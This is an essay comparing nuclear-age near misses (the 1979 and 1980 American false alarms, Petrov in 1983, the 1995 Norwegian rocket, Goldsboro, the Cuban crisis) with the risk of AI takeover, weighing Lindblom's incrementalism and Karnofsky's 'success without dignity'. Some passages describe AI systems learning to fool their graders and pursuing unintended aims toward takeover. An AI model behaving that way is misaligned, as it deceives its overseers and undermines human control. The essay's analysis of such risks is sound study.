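# Nuclear near misses and muddling through as a precedent for surviving AI

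## What surviving the nuclear age is said to show about AI

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so rival states have been able to attack each other with nuclear weapons for more than seventy-five years. Those years brought severe crises, false alarms of missile attack and accidents with the weapons. People now cite this record as a precedent in debates about artificial intelligence. Some conclude that ordinary institutions and some luck got humanity past a danger that many expected to destroy it, and that the same combination can probably get humanity past advanced AI. Others conclude that humanity has survived by luck and would be foolish to stake its future on more of it.

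Both readings are older than the worry about AI. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) called six decades without nuclear use a stunning achievement or, if not that, "stunning good fortune". He recalled that the novelist C. P. Snow had declared on the front page of the *New York Times* in 1960 that unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically, thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty", and that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. The war did not come, and in *History, Strategy, and Technology* the strategist Austin Long (2026) describes the whole period since 1945 as one of nuclear peace, "despite crises and close calls". Snow was plainly wrong that war was certain, but his failed forecast is much weaker evidence that the danger was small, since a war with a one-in-three chance of breaking out in the 1960s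 would probably not have broken out either.

### Some nuclear and AI terms

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike and the would-be attacker believes the victim would fire them. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, Matthew Bunn (2026) writes that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but offers less protection against accidents, unauthorised use, misjudgement in a crisis, or a decision based on false information. He adds that a leader might still reason that a limited strike would avert a devastating defeat and frighten the other side out of retaliating.

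Early warning systems use satellites, radars and command posts to detect and assess a missile attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground can plan to fire them after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This is called launch on warning. The plan strengthens deterrence, because an attacker can no longer hope to destroy the missiles in their silos. It also makes a false alarm far more dangerous, because the leader has to decide based on sensor readings, before anything has exploded.

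A barrier is anything that must fail before a false alarm or other error becomes a catastrophe. It can be a second sensor, a human check or a leader's refusal to launch. A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have led to catastrophe if one or more remaining barriers had not stopped it. Luck is the part of a good outcome that the people involved did not control and could not have counted on. It can be hard to tell a reliable barrier from luck. If an officer disbelieves a faulty screen, for example, whether the system or luck deserves the credit depends on whether another officer with the same training would have done the same if on duty that night.

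A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a human or automated grader, rather than by writing in the aims directly, so a system can learn to look good to the grader instead of doing what the developers wanted. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain control from humanity. People who worry about takeover regard it as a likely form of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

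### Muddling through

In political science, "muddling through" has a more exact meaning than its usual sense of getting by without much thought. The term comes from Charles Lindblom's 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", which criticizes the textbook picture of good government. In that picture, officials first settle their values, then survey every means of serving them and choose the best. Lindblom called this the root method and argued that nobody can follow it for complex problems. He held that officials actually use the branch method, in which they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one.

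The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a page of course notes, compares the two methods, and the branch method looks bad by comparison. Officials using it work out what they value while choosing what to do. Their analysis is "drastically limited" and leaves out important possible outcomes, alternative policies and values. A policy counts as good if the parties can agree on it, even when they disagree about what it is for. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals wanted to extend to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives wanted to extend it to weaken union demands for private pensions.

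Such partial analysis would be reckless if each official acted alone. Lindblom's answer was mutual adjustment, in which agencies bargain with and react to one another without a central coordinator, and one agency looks after what another neglects. Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* illustrates the idea with people who walk quickly toward each other on a busy pavement and pass without colliding, although nobody directs them. Schelling's lecture describes a nuclear case that fits well, though he did not use Lindblom's term. In the 1960s the United States pressed its allies to build up expensive conventional forces in Europe to rely less on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially held that a non-nuclear war in Europe was impossible, yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war bound to go nuclear. Schelling regarded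 this as genuine arms control, even though neither side had signed anything and the Soviet Union denied taking part.

Lindblom's argument also relied on small steps. *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), an Acquisition Talk blog post on defence procurement, reprints the central passage, in which policy is "made and re-made endlessly". Lindblom gave several reasons why policy-makers who proceed by small changes avoid serious lasting mistakes. They know from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do, and they never need to make a big jump that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new step also lets them test their forecast for the last one, and they can often fix a past error fairly quickly.

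That last reason holds only if somebody notices the error, is alive to correct it and can still undo it. In *Averting Catastrophe*, which they dedicated to Lindblom, his former associates Joseph Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examine where this condition fails. Some trials expose the entire globe at once, so waiting for errors to appear is a poor strategy. Some harms are irreversible, like the loss of a species on which a food chain depends. Evidence can also come late, as it did with the pesticide DDT, where persuasive proof of harm took some twenty-five years to accumulate. And hazards may be too numerous to watch, as with the more than sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

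A large nuclear war fails this test about as badly as anything could. Nuclear weapons policies do better, because governments can revise warning procedures, safety catches and crisis communications after each scare. So muddling through might work on the near misses, even though it could never work on the war itself, if the near misses are informative and somebody acts on them.

Later scholars have supported Lindblom's criticism more than his remedy, incrementalism. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing*, finds that evidence for the limits of individual reasoning, and for the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, has grown stronger since 1959. He also finds that incrementalism has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy for making decisions, although its separate rules of thumb thrive in many applied fields. Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, likewise gives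 only qualified support to its continued relevance as a theory of policymaking. Lindblom's work therefore gives good reason to distrust any grand plan for AI that depends on foresight, but it is weaker support for expecting things to go well without such a plan.

### "Luck could be enough"

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He called this idea "success without dignity", in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had written the year before that humanity was so unlikely to survive that people should aim instead to die with dignity.

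Karnofsky imagined a future with very little of that dignity, in which the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI stop growing in size and influence and produce no highly surprising insight. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above ten per cent. This is a low bar, and readers can easily take the slogan to mean more than that.

Karnofsky began from the thought that takeover is a fairly specific event, so people who consider it certain need to argue for it. One could reply that lasting human control is the specific outcome that needs explaining, since the people who introduced powerful technologies have seldom steered their long-run effects. Karnofsky also described how things might go well, in two stages.

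The first stage is to build AI systems of roughly human ability that do what people intend. He thought the difficulty of this depends on several things nobody could yet settle. One is whether training often rewards a system for fooling its supervisors. Another is whether a system trained on a great deal of human writing more naturally learns to do what its supervisor hopes for, or to get the most reward by any means. It also matters whether supervisors approve each step or only the final result, and whether very capable systems tend to form ambitious goals at all. Fairly simple countermeasures might improve the odds. Developers could train one AI to argue that another is dangerous and reward it when human auditors find the criticism correct, or they could provoke bad behaviour in tests and train against it.

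Karnofsky thought the models of early 2023 looked relatively favourable because they got most of their abilities from predicting text and little from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, because developers now train their leading models with a great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

The second stage is to keep anyone from later releasing a dangerous system. Karnofsky's hope here was that well-behaved AI would turn out to be cheap, so that such systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They could do safety research, find and patch security holes, or help demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose standards and monitoring. He considered three main objections: that AI may far exceed human ability before this help arrives, that ambitious and unintended aims may come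 with human-level ability, and that attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems suffice. He found each plausible but gave each less than even odds. Those odds are still compatible with a low chance of success. Suppose each objection has a 40 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and any one of them would be fatal. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent.

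Karnofsky's case draws almost nothing from nuclear history, and his reasons about training and deployment would stand without it. He used the nuclear record once, in a passage he called especially hand-wavy, where he reported an intuition that most successful human ventures look like a shambles up close. His examples included the eradication of smallpox, recent advances in solar power, and whatever has kept anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945, though he did not say what that was. The nuclear example supports the modest point that an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having.

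He wanted the claim to persuade people that their effort was worth more, not to comfort them. He reasoned that if the outcome is open, a small improvement in research, standards or security shifts the odds more than it would if doom or safety were nearly settled.

### The argument from precedent

The argument from the nuclear record is more often implied than stated. Parts of it appear in the work of Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation of new technology. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) argues that society typically manages to "adapt, and muddle through", learning by constant trial and error. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) applies the same outlook to AI. He rejects a global regulator, bans and pauses as unworkable, and expects solutions "cobbled together on the fly" through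 continuous talk among governments, developers and professional bodies. R Street, the think tank that published the study, makes a direct comparison in its list of key points, saying that treaties, sanctions and other agreements can help with some malicious uses of AI, as with nuclear and chemical weapons in the past. Malicious use by people is a narrower problem than takeover by misaligned systems, so the comparison would have to be extended to cover the case at issue here.

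Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Nuclear weapons posed a grave risk of catastrophe.
2. Humanity came through with ordinary institutions and some luck.
3. This shows a lasting capacity to handle such dangers, and not merely a lucky run.
4. AI resembles the nuclear case in the respects that mattered.
5. So ordinary effort has a fair chance of being enough with AI.

If the risk of nuclear war was always small, survival is unsurprising and is little evidence of anyone's competence. If the risk stayed large even with the institutions at work, survival looks more like luck. The step from premise 2 to premise 3 therefore requires claiming that the danger would have been grave without the institutions and that they made it much smaller. The absence of war alone cannot establish this.

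Morone and Woodhouse faced the same difficulty with civilian technology in the United States, which by their account had produced close calls and no catastrophe. The country might have been lucky, or the harm might not have appeared yet, as with slow cancers. People might have reacted to each danger separately and carried no lessons over to the next. Or the good record might have come from a deliberate process. To find out, they studied how regulators had handled five kinds of risk rather than inferring the answer from the record. They expected to find a botched job but found what they called a "surprisingly intelligent process", though it was incomplete and regulators applied it unevenly. It included protecting against the worst outcomes in advance, erring toward caution and testing for harm instead of waiting for it. Premise 3 needs evidence of that kind. The process they describe is also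 more careful than the improvisation that "muddling through" tends to suggest.

The taboo against nuclear use is a candidate for such a capacity, and Schelling gave it a large part of the credit. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of the taboo and wanted to remove it. By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was citing nineteen "peril-filled years" without nuclear use as a reason why using even a small weapon would be a political decision of the highest order. The Soviet Union later fought a damaging war in Afghanistan and, as far as Schelling could tell, nobody even considered that it might use nuclear weapons there. On this account, each year of restraint made the next more likely, and the taboo became durable. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have recovered if a president had broken it in Korea or Vietnam, and answered that we do not know. He also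 thought it worth examining whether luck had helped the taboo arise.

People who make the rival argument accept that the risk was grave and that humanity came through with ordinary institutions and some luck, but they deny that this shows a lasting ability to survive such risks. A danger that has not yet led to disaster may still do so, and Bunn points out that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up over the long term. If the chance stays constant, it comes to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a political mechanism: because disaster is improbable in any given year, governments have little reason to give up the arrangement that makes it possible. The post compares nuclear deterrence with spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool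 the planet. Governments might go on emitting greenhouse gases for decades, until a war or a pandemic interrupted the spraying and temperatures soared. Both arrangements replace a serious problem with a less frequent but much worse one. On this view, the lesson for AI is to avoid depending on good luck every year and to demand safeguards that would hold without it.

The rival argument also needs a version of premise 4, because if AI and nuclear weapons have little in common, the nuclear record is neither a reassurance nor a warning about AI. The likeness by itself does not favour either side. The historian Michael Bess groups nuclear weapons and AI with climate change and pandemics as planet-level dangers, and concludes that they require planet-level strategies and instruments, which is close to the opposite of what Thierer recommends. Refuting the argument from precedent would not refute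 Karnofsky either, since he accepts something like its conclusion on other grounds.

The historical sections cover the false alarms of 1979 to 1995, the Cuban missile crisis and how close the close calls came. They assess how grave the risk was and how much of the escape was luck (premises 1 and 2). The section on what ordinary institutions fixed and failed to fix examines whether they deserve the credit premise 2 gives them and whether they learned, as premise 3 requires. The statistics of decades without nuclear war and the problem that only survivors can examine the record also bear on premise 3, as does the dispute over human competence among people worried about AI, including Buck Shlegeris, Rohin Shah, Luke Muehlhauser and Gwern Branwen. The sections on which nuclear safeguards carry over to AI and on whether AI incidents can serve as warnings address the likeness between the two dangers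 (premise 4). The last section considers how much of the conclusion in step 5 the nuclear record supports.

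## Near misses and the false alarms of 1979 to 1995

Writers count very different things as near misses, so the number of alarming stories from the nuclear age does not show how grave the danger was. *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* (Drollette, 2023) groups together the bombs that still lie in American swamps, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders, and the spent-fuel pools at Fukushima. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen cases of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002 and excludes weapons accidents.

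Applying the earlier definition of a near miss to a real event means identifying the initiating error (such as a wrong signal, a broken part or a human slip), the barriers between it and a particular catastrophe, and which barriers held. How near the miss was depends on how many barriers remained and how reliable they were. Barriers are hardest to judge when an earlier one stopped the error before it reached them, because nobody saw whether they would work.

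The definition separates a near miss from malfunctions, accidents and crises, which people often confuse with it. A malfunction is only a fault, such as a radar going dark. A radar that shows missiles where there are none has produced an initiating error. An accident does actual damage. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea with 25 weapons aboard, and those losses were accidents whether or not any warhead came close to exploding. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders might choose to fight. It need not involve an error, though it can weaken the barriers that would stop one.

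### Why the number of barriers can mislead

Suppose three barriers stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail in one false alarm out of a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A fourth independent barrier with the same failure rate would reduce that to one in ten thousand.

Now suppose the barriers are three command posts that read the same computer's output and fail only when that output is misleading. Either all three fail or none do, so the chance that they all fail is one in ten, the same as for a single post.

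Most real systems lie somewhere in between. Suppose one alarm in fifty comes with something that defeats all three barriers at once, such as a war scare that makes everyone ready to believe the alarm. The rest of the time the barriers fail independently, and each still fails one time in ten overall. The chance that all three fail is then slightly over 2 per cent, about twenty times the figure for independent barriers. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would leave it at about 2 per cent. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still fail one time in ten.

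### How the United States checked a warning

The American warning system relied on independent checks, as Senators Hart and Goldwater describe in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles, so a natural event that set off one kind of sensor would probably not set off the other. Four command posts assessed the results: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its alternate in Maryland. For submarine-launched missiles, the satellites and the newest radars sent data straight to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own computed version, so their staff had two displays to compare.

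When something looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference call. A missile display conference involved the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and allowed first steps to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would add the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

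One of those four came on 3 October 1979, after a radar detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found it chilling and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

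According to the National Security Archive (2019), the American war plan had recently added a form of launch on warning called launch under attack. That autumn, Odom objected that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack.

### The training scenario of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that operators could not dismiss it at a glance because it did not look like earlier false warnings. The pattern fitted an attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and it also appeared at other command posts, so it did not look like a local fault.

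Staff had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

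Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a classified account, which survives with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within sixty seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles, though both were working normally, which could not be true in a real attack. Officers held a threat assessment conference and judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

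The separation between test data and live data failed, but the comparison with the sensors still worked because the simulation had entered the system downstream of them. If it had also contaminated the sensor data, the second display would have matched the first. A launch would still have required a missile attack conference, a decision by the president to retaliate, an order to the forces, and crews who carried it out, and the alarm tested none of these steps.

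Accounts differ on how far the forces reacted. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off, though neither the president nor the defence secretary was aboard the command post. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to fire. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but he was reporting secretly to the president within weeks of the event. His report is also compatible with the description of the missile crews, since crews can brace themselves at a warning without any formal change in alert level.

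### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff saw no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

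Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. The fault was in a 46-cent integrated circuit in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. To keep its lines open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing circuit replaced some zeros with twos at random.

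The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off as part of the standard response, and it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the error, and some bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers resolved this second alarm without a threat assessment conference.

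The senators concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. They reasoned that people had assessed the data at every stage, and that starting an aircraft's engines was a precaution, with many further decisions needed before an attack. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, was more worried, and testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a premature reaction could mean bombers taking off for no reason, which would be dangerous but still far from a launch. The senators also asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack right after such a fault, since confusion had persisted after they recognised the data as false.

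Brzezinski's part in these events is less reassuring. According to the account he gave Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation, but he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and put the number at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

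The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that date. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the call much better. A fault that turned zeros into twos might also explain the figure of 2,200 missiles, though not 250. On either date, Brzezinski was preparing to advise retaliation when Odom called him back because of the sensor readings, so it was not Brzezinski's scepticism that exposed the error.

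### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were very tense, and the United States was preparing to place new missiles in Europe, as Forden and colleagues describe. The computer signalled that the United States had launched a missile and, within minutes, four more, enough for the system to classify them as a missile attack.

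The satellites watched for rocket flames from an angle chosen to keep clouds and snow from causing false alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that on this night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflected sunlight. The satellite was Cosmos 1382, according to Russia Matters, and the light reflected off the tops of clouds.

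Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the next command centre that he judged the alarm false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system had a record of false alarms and had formally entered service only the previous December. Some accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing. Physics Today notes that the radars would have picked up incoming missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection could confirm his judgement but can hardly have prompted it.

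In the popular version this report prevented a nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* has Petrov "single-handedly" choosing not to recommend retaliation, with perhaps twenty minutes before the missiles would land, and suggests that a different officer might have judged otherwise. That version treats Petrov as the last barrier, or close to it. Podvig sets out the steps that would have had to follow:

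1. The command centre of the early-warning army and then that of the Air Defence Forces would assess the alarm and pass it to the General Staff, although some alarms went up the chain automatically.
2. The General Staff's duty officer would validate it and set up a call that almost certainly included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they would issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command would make them able to.
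4. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it.

Soviet planners considered and rejected launch on warning in the late 1960s. They expected enough missiles to survive an attack, and because of geography they had too little warning time to rely on anything but those missiles. In the early 1980s they began moving toward launching during an attack, but that procedure also required explosions to occur first.

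Petrov's choice was therefore an early barrier in a long series, and the first that depended on a person. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, before his assessment did. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone higher up was ready to treat it as real, and earlier errors support Podvig's view. In January 1978, while showing the system to a visiting party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data that depicted a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, but nobody started the retaliation procedure, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

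This reassurance has limits. Podvig had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no Soviet documents on such events are available. Waiting for explosions was a policy, and he accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning if the leaders had decided to. The later barriers also depended partly on Petrov. If he had confirmed the attack, the officers above him would have had to weigh a trained officer's judgment as well as a computer's alarm. Petrov had to decide without knowing how the levels above him would react, so stopping a false alarm could be hard even at an early stage.

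### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the island of Andøya in northern Norway to study the Northern Lights. The rocket climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Its track looked to the radar crew like that of a Trident II, a missile carried by American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crew, and the rocket was much larger than any that scientists had launched from the site before.

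What happened next is disputed. According to RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018), President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase within minutes of the radar operators' alert. The briefcase, called the Cheget, is a communications terminal. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one too. EurAsian Times' *"5 Minutes" To Nuclear Attack!* recounts that Yeltsin told reporters the next day he had used his "little black case" for the first time to contact the military command while they tracked the missile. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, states on a history page that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack.

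Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcases that day. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day. The first Russian news report also claimed that missile defences had shot the rocket down, though Russia had none in the region. The agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

Podvig draws partly on a London workshop where Benoît Pelopidas brought together Norwegian, American and Russian participants for the first time. Pelopidas reached a different verdict from the same testimony, and *The closest we came to nuclear war* still treats the event as an exemplary case of near use.

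The notification was the barrier that failed. Continued radar tracking was probably the check that ended the alarm, since the rocket was flying toward the North Pole and not toward Russia. Popular accounts give Yeltsin about five minutes to decide, which assumes he had to choose whether to launch before impact. If the Soviet procedure still applied, he and the two others could at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions. No account claims that they issued the command. Despite its reputation, the 1995 incident is therefore the weakest of the four as a near miss of nuclear war.

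### The bombs at Goldsboro

A bomber crash in 1961 nearly caused an accidental nuclear explosion. It probably would not have started a war, though weapons scientists at the Sandia laboratory had warned in 1959 that someone might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of an attack.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 official review that traces what happened to one of them. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a safety pin that the crew could remove from the cockpit with a lanyard. This armed a generator, which powered the bomb as it fell. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. A single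 switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and had left on "safe", prevented the explosion.

Parker Jones, a government weapons-safety expert, reviewed the case in 1969. According to the Commercial Dispatch (2013), he found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only a low-voltage switch remained. Maggelet (2013) rejects the claim that the bomb was one step from detonation. He argues that two crew members had to apply power from the aircraft, at a specific voltage and for a specific time, before that switch could turn to "arm".

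Maggelet describes how the switch was meant to work, but a crash can bypass that procedure. When the second bomb hit the ground, the impact turned its switch's indicator to "armed" without any action by the crew, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The bomb was not close to exploding, because the impact also broke the switch's contacts, and the high-voltage battery had never started because the parachute had not opened. Sandia engineers also recalled some thirty incidents in which the same type of switch had operated inadvertently. Without the number of switches in service, these incidents don't give a failure rate, but they show that the switch did not always hold.

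So the one effective barrier that held on the first bomb was imperfect. In an internal film that Wellerstein describes, the engineers noted that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, and others that all but one switch had operated. Both statements are true, because the first is about the outcome and the second is about how much protection was left.

Goldsboro also clearly shows how one event can defeat several safeguards at once. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon had four separate control mechanisms. But several of the safeguards were meant to confirm that an aircraft had dropped the bomb, and an aircraft that breaks up in flight also releases its bombs. The breakup defeated those safeguards together, so the number of mechanisms was a poor guide to the protection they gave.

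### Sensors, calm and doubt

In the two American alarms, officers ruled out an attack mainly by checking independent sensors. They could see that satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing, which is much stronger evidence than a hunch. The other cases had less redundancy. The picture that Petrov's crew examined came from the same satellites that had produced the alarm, and in 1995 the Russians had to judge the rocket largely by its flight path. At Goldsboro nobody could intervene once the aircraft had broken up, so preventing a nuclear explosion depended entirely on the bombs' hardware.

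None of the four false alarms happened during an acute confrontation. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) compares the alarms of 1983 and 1995 partly because their security environments differed so much. Although 1983 was a tense year, Petrov could still reason that nobody starts a nuclear war out of nowhere with five missiles. Podvig thinks Soviet officers generally expected a nuclear attack to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, and that this expectation helped them dismiss false alarms as faults.

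Their doubt also came from knowing that the Soviet warning system often broke down. An officer who has seen many false alarms has good reason to distrust the next one. Better sensors should produce fewer false alarms, but people may then be more likely to believe the ones that still occur.

Political calm and human doubt are therefore not independent barriers. In a serious crisis, an officer loses the best reason to disbelieve the screen, commanders raise alert levels, and leaders begin to expect an attack. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the American alarms, argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during serious tension with Moscow, or if they had coincided with real Soviet missile tests. Officials might then have been jumpier and sent bombers into the air, or worse. The barriers' good record in quieter times is weak evidence of how often they would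 have failed together in October 1962.

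## Control and luck in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union openly confronted each other over Cuba, and many people on both sides thought war might begin within days. The crisis strained the barriers to nuclear war far more than the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 did.

On 16 October President John F. Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent them partly to protect Cuba from an American invasion and partly, as Hatfield explains in *Luck in war* (2013), to offset a large American lead in long-range missiles. Kennedy debated in secret for six days with a group of advisers called ExComm. On 22 October he demanded on television that the Soviets remove the missiles, and announced a naval blockade to stop more from arriving. On Saturday 27 October several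 dangerous incidents happened within hours of each other. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The danger continued after that announcement. Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use in battle, were still on the island. American forces were still at DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert level, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

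### What the leaders chose

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted one large attack to destroy the missiles and the rest of Cuba's military power. Chatham House notes that Kennedy's military advisers kept pressing for a full invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade instead. Khrushchev could respond by turning his ships around, without any loss of life, and Kennedy could still order an air strike later. The blockade was the military option closest to what Lindblom recommended: a limited step that left room to correct a mistake.

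Having time to deliberate made that choice easier. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, later wrote that if the president and his advisers had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. They could have had more time if American officials had not suspended U-2 flights over the missile areas for six weeks for political reasons. Hatfield counts this delay as bad luck, because the missiles were closer to readiness when the Americans found them.

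The settlement was also deliberate. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* recounts that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy at the start to make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. The United States had fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove them within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Unofficial intermediaries held other talks, some of them in a Chinese restaurant in Washington. The terms Khrushchev accepted looked like a defeat because he could not reveal what he had received in exchange.

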